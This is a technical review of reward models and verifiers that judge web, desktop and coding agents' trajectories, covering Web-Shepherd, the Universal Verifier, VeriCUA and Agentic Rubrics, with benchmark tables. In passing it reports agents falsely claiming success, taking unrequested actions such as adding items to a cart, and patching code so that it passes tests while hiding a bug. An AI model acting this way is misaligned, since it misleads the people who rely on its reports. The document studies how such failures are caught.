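The researchers ran a practical test on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks with corrected success rules. At each step, they sampled the policy 20 times, took up to five of the most frequent actions as candidates, and executed the one with the highest reward.

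| Source of reward | GPT-4o-mini agent | GPT-4o agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted, with checklist | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.5% | 39.4% |

With the 8B model's guidance, the weaker agent solved 18 more tasks and the stronger one solved 13 more. But on the code-hosting site, the GPT-4o agent's success rate fell from 56% to 47%. The only prompted judge in this comparison was the weak GPT-4o-mini, so the experiment cannot show that a trained model guides agents better than a strong prompted judge.

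The number of rejected actions in training also made a large difference. Guided success was 24.8% with one rejected action for each expert action, barely above the rate without guidance, and rose to 32.1% with four.

Kim and colleagues put the cost of 1,000 assessments at $4.67 for the 3B Web-Shepherd model, $43.57 for GPT-4o-mini and $435.74 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o-mini figure looks too high. An assessment uses about 81,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, so 1,000 assessments would cost about $13 at that model's launch prices of $0.15 and $0.60 per million tokens. Web-Shepherd would then cost about a third as much as GPT-4o-mini, rather than the tenth that the paper reports. Kim and colleagues also assume that the rented graphics processor running Web-Shepherd is always busy.

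### Do step rewards add up to a verdict?

A reward of 0.75 in the headphones example means roughly that three of the four subgoals look complete, not that the run has a 75% chance of success. The task succeeds only if the agent meets every requirement, but the reward averages over them. If the agent sorts the list correctly and then adds the second-cheapest pair, the first three items remain satisfied and the run can still end at 0.75. Using the lowest item score instead of the average would catch this error, as long as the model noticed the wrong product. No way of combining the item scores would catch an unwanted action that the checklist doesn't mention, such as adding a warranty.

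Summing the rewards would be worse, because each one measures total progress so far. The three steps above add up to 1.50, but an agent that scrolled up and down ten times while the reward stayed at 0.50 would get a total of 5.0. Summing the changes in reward avoids this, but the result depends only on the first and last values, so the final reward is the obvious choice for a verdict.

There is some evidence that Web-Shepherd's rewards help distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Kim and colleagues plotted 30 successful and 30 failed runs, and the reward rose steadily in the successes but stayed fairly flat in the failures. They also subtracted the average of a run's earlier rewards from its final one. With the 3B model, runs with a larger difference succeeded more often, while GPT-4o-mini's rewards had no clear relation to success. The test was fairly demanding because the runs came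 from guided search, which favours actions that the model overrates. But these trends don't show how many failed runs a given reward threshold would accept. Until someone measures that, the results support using Web-Shepherd to choose between actions, but not to replace an outcome judge.

### WebArbiter and later models

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the checklist with comparisons between two actions at a time. The model writes criteria suited to the task and the current page, applies them to both actions, and names the better one. If there are more than two candidates, a knockout tournament picks the winner.

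WebArbiter uses the same preference data as Web-Shepherd. It first learned to imitate judgments that OpenAI's o3 wrote for 10,000 of the pairs. Reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs then rewarded verdicts that matched the expert's choice, which can correct errors the model learned from o3. Both stages were important. On the researchers' new benchmark, WebPRMBench, the full method scored 74.6%, while reinforcement learning without the o3 examples reached at most 58.8%.

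WebPRMBench has 1,150 steps from four sources, again with one correct and four rejected actions per step. The score is the share of steps on which the correct action beats all four rejected ones. Web-Shepherd 8B scored 43.3%, below a prompted GPT-4o-mini at 56.9% and GPT-5 at 65.5%. One of the four sources is Mind2Web, which Web-Shepherd's annotators also used for their list of websites. Without the Mind2Web steps, WebArbiter's lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 9.1 points to 3.1.

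Peng and colleagues argue that WebArbiter's training pairs were too easy. Only 24% of them had two actions of the same type whose targets were both on the page. In many of the others, a model could reject an action because its target didn't exist, without understanding the task. To build harder pairs, they mapped how each site's buttons and links connect across successful runs. They used the map to choose plausible mistakes, such as clicking a link with similar wording or pressing the search button before typing a query. In about 75% of the new pairs, the actions match in type and have real targets. In another sample of 100, 12 rejected actions were valid, down from 30. They call the resulting models SurfPRM.

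The table gives the published results, except those for the Mind2Web steps. The guided success rates are averages over WebArena-Lite's five sites, weighted equally, so they differ slightly from the rates given earlier.

| Source of reward | WebPRMBench | GPT-4o-mini agent | GPT-4o agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 23.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 58.9% | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 66.5% | | |
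| Gemini 3.7 Flash, prompted | 68.7% | | |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 33.1% | 34.3% | 40.7% |
| WebArbiter 7B | 69.6% | 40.5% | 47.0% |
| SurfPRM 9B | 68.3% | 36.3% | 46.1% |

The best trained models are now about level with the best prompted one at ranking actions, though they are probably much smaller. SurfPRM beat a model trained on 10,000 of WebArbiter's pairs, by 68.3% to 64.6% with the same base model, but it has not beaten the full WebArbiter. The benefit of training seems to shrink as base models improve. Training on SurfPRM's data added 14 points to Qwen2.5-3B but only 4 to the newer and larger Qwen3.5-9B.

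However, the ranking scores are a poor guide to usefulness. Web-Shepherd ranks actions far worse than GPT-4o-mini on WebPRMBench, yet it helps both agents much more. Its accuracy on WebArena steps is 96% on its own benchmark but 44% on WebPRMBench. The choice of rejected actions may explain much of this, since a benchmark's wrong actions can differ from the ones an agent actually proposes. A better comparison would have strong prompted models guide the same agents. It should also include newer agents, because GPT-4o's success rate on these tasks is less than half that of the best current agents on the full WebArena.

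Web-Shepherd sometimes gives a low reward to a scroll that would reveal the button the agent needs. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) addresses this kind of error by giving the reward model a prediction of the page that each action would lead to. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) uses a checklist reward modelled on Web-Shepherd's in a search that can return to earlier pages. The search prioritizes reversible actions and delays those that might permanently change the site, such as submitting a form. With GPT-4o as the policy, WebOperator solved 54.6% of WebArena's tasks. The reward model accounts for only part of this result, because the system also filters out invalid actions and merges duplicates.

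## The Universal Verifier: a prompted judge built for web trajectories

A developer can also improve a judge without training it, by changing what it reads and the criteria it applies. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such judge, Microsoft Research's Universal Verifier. Running on GPT-5.2, it accepted about 1% of the failed web trajectories in one human-labelled set and 8% in another. It also rejected about a third of the successful ones in each set.

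### Four design principles

The first principle is to write specific criteria that don't overlap. A model starts by turning the task into a rubric, with points for each criterion. Rosset and colleagues credit about half of their progress to better rubrics. Models tend to add requirements the user never stated. One task, for example, asked for a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers. An early rubric also included criteria for ticket information and two kinds of link, so the agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those three criteria, it earned 5 of 6 and passed. The model writes the rubric without seeing the trajectory, because when it could see it, it tended to choose criteria the agent had already met.

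The second is to score process and outcome separately. The process score is a single number for the whole run:

process score = points earned / points available,

counting only the criteria that apply. One task asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or a note if there were no flights. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for searching, 7 of 7 for checking availability and 1 of 4 for the price, so its score was 10/13, or 77%. If there had been no flights, the price criterion would have dropped out, leaving 9/9. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

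Third, the process score should penalise only avoidable mistakes, and each only once. In one run, the agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname, and picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

Deciding what an agent could have avoided is hard for a prompted judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from GPT-5.6 models with human labels for every step of 305 desktop runs. At its highest reasoning setting, the largest model had an F1 score of 94.3 on whether a step completed a subgoal, close to a second human's 97.6. On whether the subgoal was feasible, the model scored 61.9 and the second human 91.6. The model judged subgoals infeasible on about 5% of steps, compared with 15% for people.

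The fourth principle concerns which screenshots the judge reads. A judge can miss the important screenshot if it reads all of them at once, and may never see it if it reads only the last few. The Universal Verifier instead selects screenshots separately for each criterion, whereas WebJudge selects them for the task as a whole.

### One trajectory, from criteria to verdict

In one published example, the agent has to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The verifier works through the run as follows:

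1. *Criteria.* The model writes three: identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and go through the purchase up to the point of payment, which the agent should not pass without permission.
2. *Relevance.* The model rates each of the 14 screenshots from 0 to 10 for each criterion. The tenth screenshot gets 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the other two criteria. The last gets 0, 6 and 10.
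3. *Evidence.* For each criterion, the model examines the highest-rated screenshots and notes what they show.
4. *Scoring.* The model scores the criteria from the agent's text alone, then again with the screenshots, which take precedence. Here the agent had written the brand "Cardon" as "Caron", and the second pass cost it a point.
5. *Side effects.* Another pass looks for unrequested actions. In a different run, the agent was only supposed to compare shipping options for a vehicle part but added it to the cart.
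6. *Outcome.* The model decides whether the user got what they wanted. Under the published rules, stopping at the checkout with the right product is a success, and a misspelt brand name would probably count as a minor slip.

Some small discrepancies are serious. In another run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the figure in the abstract the agent had opened was 2.8%. The verifier caught the error, which a person could easily have missed.

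The Universal Verifier needs about 65 model calls to judge a run with 47 screenshots, although most of them can run in parallel and a smaller model can rate the screenshots.

### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, which has human labels for both process and outcome. Microsoft experts labelled 140 trajectories, and annotators from Browserbase, a browser-automation company, labelled another 106, with at least two people per trajectory. All 246 come from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent, so the benchmark doesn't test how the verifier handles other agents' mistakes.

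The main measure is *Cohen's κ*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The table shows outcome results on the 140 trajectories. An agreement score of 0 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect agreement. The WebVoyager judge is an older prompted judge that reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer.

| Judge | Model | κ | Successes rejected | Failures accepted |
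| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 24% | 45% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 44% | 10% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 33% | 22% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 57% | 7% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 0.53 | 12% | 36% |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 0.59 | 25% | 15% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 32% | 1% |

The design helps, since the Universal Verifier has the highest κ with each of the three models. Giving the older judges GPT-5.2 raised WebVoyager's κ only modestly and lowered WebJudge's. But the low false positive rate comes more from the model. Switching WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 cut its rate from 45% to 10%, while the Universal Verifier with GPT-4o still accepted 36% of failures. With GPT-5.2, the design helps the judge accept fewer failures without rejecting as many successes as the older judges do.

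The 1% figure is also optimistic. The set has only about 59 failures, so even a verifier that accepted none of them could still accept up to about 5% of failures in general. And the researchers used these same trajectories to develop the verifier.

On the Browserbase trajectories, the false positive rates were 60% for WebVoyager, 40% for WebJudge and 8% for the Universal Verifier, whose κ was 0.58. Rosset and colleagues conclude that it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. However, those labels date from after the annotators had read the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. Here are the results from before and after:

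| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| κ, verifier and annotators | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| κ, between annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Successes the verifier rejected | 62% | 35% |

Before the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, it matched their majority verdict on 79% of trajectories, and two annotators matched each other on 80%. The researchers' conclusion therefore holds for raw agreement but not for κ, because the verifier accepted far fewer trajectories than the annotators did.

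The annotators changed 34 outcome judgments after reading the verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly justified. One annotator had accepted the car an agent chose as the cheapest used Porsche, then read in the verdict that the same page listed a cheaper one. In other cases, the annotators may have deferred to a confidently worded explanation. A third group of annotators could help distinguish justified changes from deference by judging the changed cases without knowing which judgment was the verifier's.

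The Universal Verifier's results cast doubt on some published scores, even after accounting for its strictness. On the WebVoyager benchmark, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% under the original judge and 37.9% under the Universal Verifier. If the verifier also rejects 32% of successes and accepts 1% of failures on WebVoyager, the real rate is about 55%.

### An AI agent as the designer

The human expert spent three weeks and 32 experiments on the verifier, which has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. Rosset and colleagues then deleted the prompts and had Claude Opus 4.6, working in Anthropic's coding scaffold, write new ones. After about a day, or 5% of the expert's time, the agent's version levelled off at a κ of around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert's. The researchers describe this as 70% of expert quality, although 0.55 is nearer 80% of 0.7. The agent also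 had the advantage of starting with the expert's code and the design principles.

The agent mostly made small changes in response to individual errors, while the expert drew general rules from the errors, such as separating minor faults from critical ones. These rules produced the largest improvements. When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it did slightly better than the expert. Its most useful change was to show the process score to the model that decides the outcome. But κ varied from 0.64 to 0.71 between runs with identical prompts, so a small gain could be due to chance.

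### Prompted and trained judges on desktop tasks

*CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, has 272 expert-labelled trajectories from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications. These are the results with the same prompt for every model:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5V 106B | General | 80.1% | 77.0% | 16.5% |
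| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | General | 76.5% | 74.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | General | 75.4% | 69.1% | 18.0% |
| GUI-OWL 32B | Computer use | 73.2% | 71.2% | 24.8% |
| GUI-OWL 7B | Computer use | 69.9% | 76.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | General | 59.6% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| SE-WSM 7B | Judging | 54.8% | 20.1% | 9.0% |

The only model trained as a judge came last, below the Qwen model it was built on. It was trained on 860 trajectories from 43 tasks in the Chrome browser, with labels from GPT-4o, so the result is stronger evidence against training on narrow data than against training judges in general.

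The newer *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, training models with 9 and 35 billion parameters on nearly 100,000 judgments of web, phone and desktop runs. These models match commercial judges and cost a thirtieth to a sixtieth as much as the most capable ones. *OSReward* also tested 27 prompted judges against human labels. On the hardest 284 trajectories, even the best judge was right less than 70% of the time, and the judges' most common error was accepting an agent's false report of success.

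### Inspecting the application

Some results never appear on screen. In one CUARewardBench task, the agent had to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes, and no screenshot showed the file size. Missing on-screen evidence caused only one of the 53 GLM-4.5V errors that the Youtu-Agent Team analysed, but inspecting files can also prevent errors in reading screenshots. In another case, an agent missed the last few characters when striking through a line, and the judge didn't notice, though a program could have read the formatting directly from the file.

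*OpenComputer* (2026) prepares for such checks by giving each application its own program for querying files, settings and other stored data. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), released in October, writes its checks for each task. After the agent stops, the verifier identifies which applications and databases are present, lists the task's requirements, and chooses what to inspect. It can use the agent's claim of success to decide where to look, but not to confirm a requirement. One reliable reading of stored data can confirm a requirement, while rejecting it takes two separate checks. If a requirement remains unsettled and none has failed, the verifier abstains.

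For example, a phone agent that was asked to record one video recorded three. A judge that read the final screenshot accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's storage and rejected it.

On 361 OSWorld tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, the results were:

| Verifier | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading judge | 75.0% | 27.9% | 0% |
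| One generated script per task | 78.1% | 25.9% | 0% |
| VeriCUA | 71.3% | 13.9% | 22% |

The labels came from the benchmark's own scripts, and about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives were successes that the scripts had wrongly rejected. The reading judge was also weak, since it saw only the instruction and the final screenshot.

### How abstaining changes the comparison

The table counts every undecided case as a rejection, so a case that VeriCUA cannot settle can never become a false positive. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

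| | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 successes | 114 | 4 | 42 |
| 201 failures | 28 | 136 | 37 |

Leaving out the undecided cases would raise VeriCUA's false positive rate to 17%, and it would accept 97% of the remaining successes, but the comparison would be unfair because the reading judge had to decide the hard cases too. If VeriCUA had decided each undecided case by coin toss, it would have accepted 23% of failures and 84% of successes. About two thirds of its 14-point lead in false positives therefore depends on being allowed to abstain. VeriCUA would still lead in accuracy without abstaining, with about 80% against the reading judge's 73%, whether its undecided cases are settled by coin toss or counted as rejections.

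Voting can have the same effect. The Youtu-Agent Team combined three prompted judges and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. Compared with a majority vote, this raised precision from 82% to 90%, but it left about a third of the trajectories undecided and reduced the share of successes accepted from 86% to 57%. This may suit a developer filtering training data, but it would distort a comparison between agents if one agent's work was harder to check.

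VAGEN always gives a verdict, so it offers a cleaner test of whether inspecting the computer helps. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave it the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough to decide, it looks at earlier screenshots, and then runs commands or operates the computer itself. On OSWorld tasks, it agreed with human labels 92.9% of the time. The best reading judge, which used the same model and saw the last 15 screenshots and all the actions, agreed 84.7% of the time. Their precision and recall imply that VAGEN accepted about 12% of failures and the reading judge about 24%. Without the tools for inspecting the computer, VAGEN did no better than a reading judge.

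VAGEN's verdicts also worked better as a training reward. Reinforcement learning with them raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 22.4% to 34.3%, 3.8 points higher than with the next best verifier. But judges that can inspect the environment still make many errors. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on search, database and desktop tasks, and found that access to tools and the environment raised the average F1 score by 0.13, to only 0.72.

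A verifier also needs access to the computer as the agent left it, which it rarely has for a live website or an old recording. When VeriCUA had only recordings, it was right on 87.2% of the OSReward trajectories, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. On the hard subset, VeriCUA scored 70.4% and the single call 57.0%, but VeriCUA used about 350,000 tokens per trajectory.

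## LLM-as-a-Verifier and Agentic Rubrics: selection without training

Two methods from 2026 select among coding agents' attempts by prompting models, without training them. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) give a judge model a short prompt and use the probabilities it assigns to possible scores. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, from Scale AI, has an agent study the repository and write grading criteria for each task. LLM-as-a-Verifier raised the success rates of strong agents by two to five points, and Agentic Rubrics raised those of much weaker agents by 15 to 18 points.

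### Expected scores

A standard LLM judge outputs one score, such as 4 out of 5, and often gives two long trajectories the same score. When Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare trajectories from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 27% of comparisons were ties. The model computes a probability for every possible score before it outputs one. LLM-as-a-Verifier multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds the results to get the *expected score*.

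The prompt shows the judge two trajectories and asks it to analyse both, then rate each from 1 to 20. Letters stand for the 20 levels, so that each level is a single token. The judge repeats this K times for each of C criteria, and the reward is the average:

R = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) φ(v_g).

Here v_g is one of the 20 score tokens, p(v_g) is the probability the model gives it in that reading, and φ(v_g) is the token's numeric value. The standard setting is eight readings for each of three criteria: whether the trajectory meets all the requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

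Suppose that in one reading the model spreads its probability like this (the numbers are invented):

| | 15 | 16 | 18 | 19 | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 17.9 |
| Trajectory B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 16.9 |

The likeliest score is 18 for both, so a standard judge would call a tie. The expected scores put A ahead by one point.

Earlier work had already studied expected scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean of the judge's score distribution consistently beat the most likely score, although the two often become similar once the judge has reasoned in writing. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that the mean usually works better. However, the best range of scores varied between judges and datasets, so 20 levels may not suit every model.

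### One pair, read 100 times

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. Kwok and colleagues examined two attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. In the successful one, the agent let the original query finish, which took 5 minutes and 3 seconds, and compared its output with the new query's. In the failed one, the agent gave up on the original query after 5 minutes and 2 seconds. It then added indexes to a copy of the database so that the original query would run faster there, and used the output from the copy as its reference. This is unsound because the indexes can change the order of tied rows, and the query returns only the first 500 rows.

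Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the flaw but described it mildly, as if it hardly mattered. These are the results of 100 readings of the pair:

| Scoring method | Successful attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likeliest score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The standard judge never picked the failed attempt, but it usually tied the two. If a coin toss settled its ties, it would pick the successful attempt 56% of the time, so the expected score on 20 levels is a real improvement for this pair. The 20-level version would still be ahead in a vote among eight readings, where it would be right about 95% of the time, compared with about 82% for the standard judge.

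### Ties and repeated readings

Across many pairs, the benefit is harder to see. Kwok and colleagues measure how often the successful trajectory gets the strictly higher score, so a tie counts as an error. This matters in a test they ran with GPT-5.5, which does not return token probabilities. They had GPT-5.5 write an analysis, then passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does return them, to produce the expected score. The last column shows what GPT-5.5's own scores would achieve if a coin toss settled the ties:

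| Readings | GPT-5.5 with Gemini's expected score | GPT-5.5's own scores | Ties | Own scores with coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.1% | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 81.2% | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% |

The advantage of expected scores disappears when ties are broken by coin toss. This is the fairer comparison for selection, where a system has to submit something even if two attempts tie. The advantage also seems to disappear with Gemini's own scores. With 16 readings, the standard judge was right in about 75% of comparisons and tied in 5.5%. Breaking those ties by coin toss would bring it level with the 77.5% for expected scores. Expected scores may therefore reduce the number of readings needed more than they improve the final ranking.

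Reading the pair 16 times instead of once raised the accuracy of expected scores from 74.7% to 77.5%. Combining the three criteria gave 78.3%, against 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them. These gains level off for a reason that Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, work out. If a judge misranks a pair with probability p, the error splits into two parts:

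p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first part is squared bias and the second is variance. For the database pair, p is 0.23, so squared bias is 0.05 and variance is 0.18. Most of the error is therefore noise that averaging can remove. But if a judge gets a pair wrong more often than right, averaging pushes p towards 1, until the judge makes the same mistake every time.

Buvanesh and colleagues had two small models judge their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. They estimate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking errors that remain even with unlimited readings. The plateau in Kwok and colleagues' results looks similar, though agent trajectories differ from these problems.

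### The tournament

Comparing every pair among 20 attempts takes 190 comparisons. With eight readings and three criteria, each comparison takes 24 model calls, all of which include two full trajectories. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons with a *pivot tournament*:

1. *Ring.* The system arranges the attempts in a random circle and compares each with its neighbours. Every attempt appears once as trajectory A and once as trajectory B, which balances out any preference the judge has for one position.
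2. *Pivots.* The attempts with the best results so far become pivots.
3. *Remaining comparisons.* The system compares every attempt with every pivot and submits the one with the highest average result.

A comparison does not produce an outright winner. After rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1, the system gives attempt i a share of the win,

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))),

and j gets the rest. If the two trajectories in the invented example kept those scores in all 24 readings, their rewards would be 0.89 and 0.84, and A would get 0.513 of a win. Even the largest possible difference, 1, gives only 0.73. Over this range the formula is nearly a straight line, so the tournament amounts to averaging each attempt's lead over its opponents.

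On 20 attempts per task from a weaker agent, the savings were large and the loss small:

| Method | Total comparisons | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | | 52.6% |
| Tournament, 1 pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Tournament, 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Tournament, 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

A single pivot gives nearly all of the improvement. V1, an earlier method that pairs attempts with similar scores, reached at most 65.9%, with 7,000 comparisons.

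### Results with strong agents

The main results use far fewer attempts. On Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 made five attempts per task. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each made one attempt per task. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark | One attempt | LLM-as-a-Verifier | Perfect selector | Share of the gap captured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
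| Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

With three attempts the tournament plays no part, because the ring already covers all three pairs.

The 76.1% on SWE-bench is an average over three models, and always submitting Claude's attempt would have scored 76.8%. The method beats that by 1.4 points, or seven tasks. The two agents in the OpenHands test differed more in performance, so a critic could gain more there just by recognising the better one. A perfect selector probably does better with three different models than with three attempts by one, since different models tend to fail on different tasks.

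The Terminal-Bench gain is only three tasks out of 89, but similar gains with other agents make it more convincing. In an April announcement, Kwok and colleagues reported a rise from 81.8% to 86.4% with Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called ForgeCode. The paper reports 79.4% for the same model in another scaffold, compared with 74.7% for one attempt. The labels are a weakness, because these results predate a May release in which Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed problems in 28 of the 89 tasks.

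Terminal-Bench has since changed again. Version 4.0 leaves out tasks that had become too easy, which gives a verifier more room to improve results. On that version, Buvanesh and colleagues report a gap between pass@1 and pass@5 of 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1.

Kwok and colleagues also compared their method with simpler judges on SWE-bench Lite, using a weak agent that solved 23.5% of tasks in one attempt. Judging each attempt separately raised this to 29.7%, and V1 raised it to 31.0%. LLM-as-a-Verifier reached 33.0%, which is six more of the 300 tasks than V1.

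The method needs token probabilities from the judge, which rules out several leading models that do not return them. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran the method using scores the judge wrote as text instead, and most scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55.

### Scoring during a run

The same scores can also be used to select an agent's next action, as in Nebius's one-step lookahead. Choosing among nine proposed actions at each step raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on Terminal-Bench from 49.8% to 54.3%. In Nebius's 2024 experiments, lookahead with a prompted GPT-4o as the judge brought no improvement, so newer judges may have made lookahead work without a trained critic.

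Kwok and colleagues also propose showing developers the score while an agent works, as a measure of progress. The score rises during successful runs, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between score and step number. But the correlation is 0.77 in failed runs, so a rising score is weak evidence that a run will succeed.

### Criteria written from the repository

LLM-as-a-Verifier uses the same three criteria for every coding task. Agentic Rubrics writes new ones for each issue. An agent driven by Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets up to 30 turns to search the repository, read the relevant code and write a rubric with four groups of criteria:

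- *File change* covers whether the edits are in the right place and no larger than necessary.
- *Spec alignment* covers the requirements in the issue.
- *Integrity* covers shortcuts such as weakening a test.
- *Runtime* covers how the changed code should behave.

Each criterion has a weight w of 1, 2 or 3, where 3 means essential. GPT-5 then reads the issue, the patch and the rubric, and gives each criterion a grade s of 1 or 0. The patch's score is

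S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

An invented rubric for the `parse_date` issue might require that the function return nothing for any blank input (weight 3), that it still raise an error for text that isn't a date (weight 3), that the change stay inside the function (weight 2) and that existing tests remain intact (weight 1). A patch that handles empty text but not spaces fails the first criterion and scores 6/9, or 0.67. A patch that returns nothing whenever the converter crashes fails the second and also scores 0.67. A correct patch scores 1. The rubric ranks the correct patch first only because its author thought of both mistakes, as the author of a test suite would also have to do.

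The agent can name real functions and files because it has seen them. When Sonnet wrote rubrics from the issue alone, selection was 4.0 points worse for one policy and 1.4 points worse for the other.

### The baselines

Two Qwen models made 16 attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified, and each method picked one:

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
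| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| "Patch classifier" (prompted GPT-5) | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect selector | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Unlike SWE-Gym's trained verifier, the "patch classifier" in this table is an ordinary GPT-5 prompted to judge whether the patch resolves the issue. The table therefore includes no trained verifiers, only different ways of using prompted models, plus tests and a simple text comparison.

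All the methods also judge the patch without the trajectory. The researchers chose this partly because R2E-Gym's trajectory-reading model seemed to trust agents' confident comments. But that model selected worse when it saw only the patch, so a judge that read the trajectories might have done better than any method here. The tests were also at a disadvantage because the researchers scored patches on the new tests alone, without the projects' existing tests, which had helped R2E-Gym.

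Rubrics closed 63% of the gap for the weaker policy and 56% for the stronger one. Asking GPT-5 directly, without a rubric, closed 50% and 41%, so most of the benefit doesn't require a rubric. The reported uncertainty on the 54.2% is about 2.2 points, so the 4.0-point lead for one policy is suggestive on its own. The result is more convincing because rubrics also led for the other policy.

The model that writes the rubric matters more than the one that grades with it. For Qwen3-Coder's attempts, rubrics from the best models gave about 54%, while those from Qwen3-32B gave about 43%. The latter is well below what GPT-5 achieved with no rubric. Changing the grader from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting raised the result only from 52.6% to 55.0%. Grading was also consistent, with GPT-5 changing its answer on only two of Sonnet's criteria when it graded 100 of them five times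 each.

A rubric costs about 25 cents and applies to all 16 attempts, so the total is 29 cents per task, compared with 52 cents for generated tests.

### Patches that pass the tests but score low

Rubric scores mostly agree with the hidden tests, with an AUC of 0.886 on Qwen3-32B's patches. Hidden tests accept many wrong patches, so a disagreement does not necessarily mean the rubric score is wrong.

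In one matplotlib task, saving a figure with an inset plot crashed under the "tight" layout setting. The agent's patch avoided the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero. The patch passed the hidden tests, but the layout now ignored the inset, so the figure could come out wrong. The rubric required the inset to keep its correct position and size, so the patch scored low.

To find out how often a low score is justified, the researchers examined, from 100 tasks, patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. They judged 54% of the failed criteria useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or in conflict with the task.

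GPT-5, rather than people, made these judgments, and it had also graded the patches. It had the original fix and the hidden tests as a reference, but it may still have been biased toward its own grades. The 54% is also a share of failed criteria, so it does not mean that 54% of the low-scoring patches were wrong.

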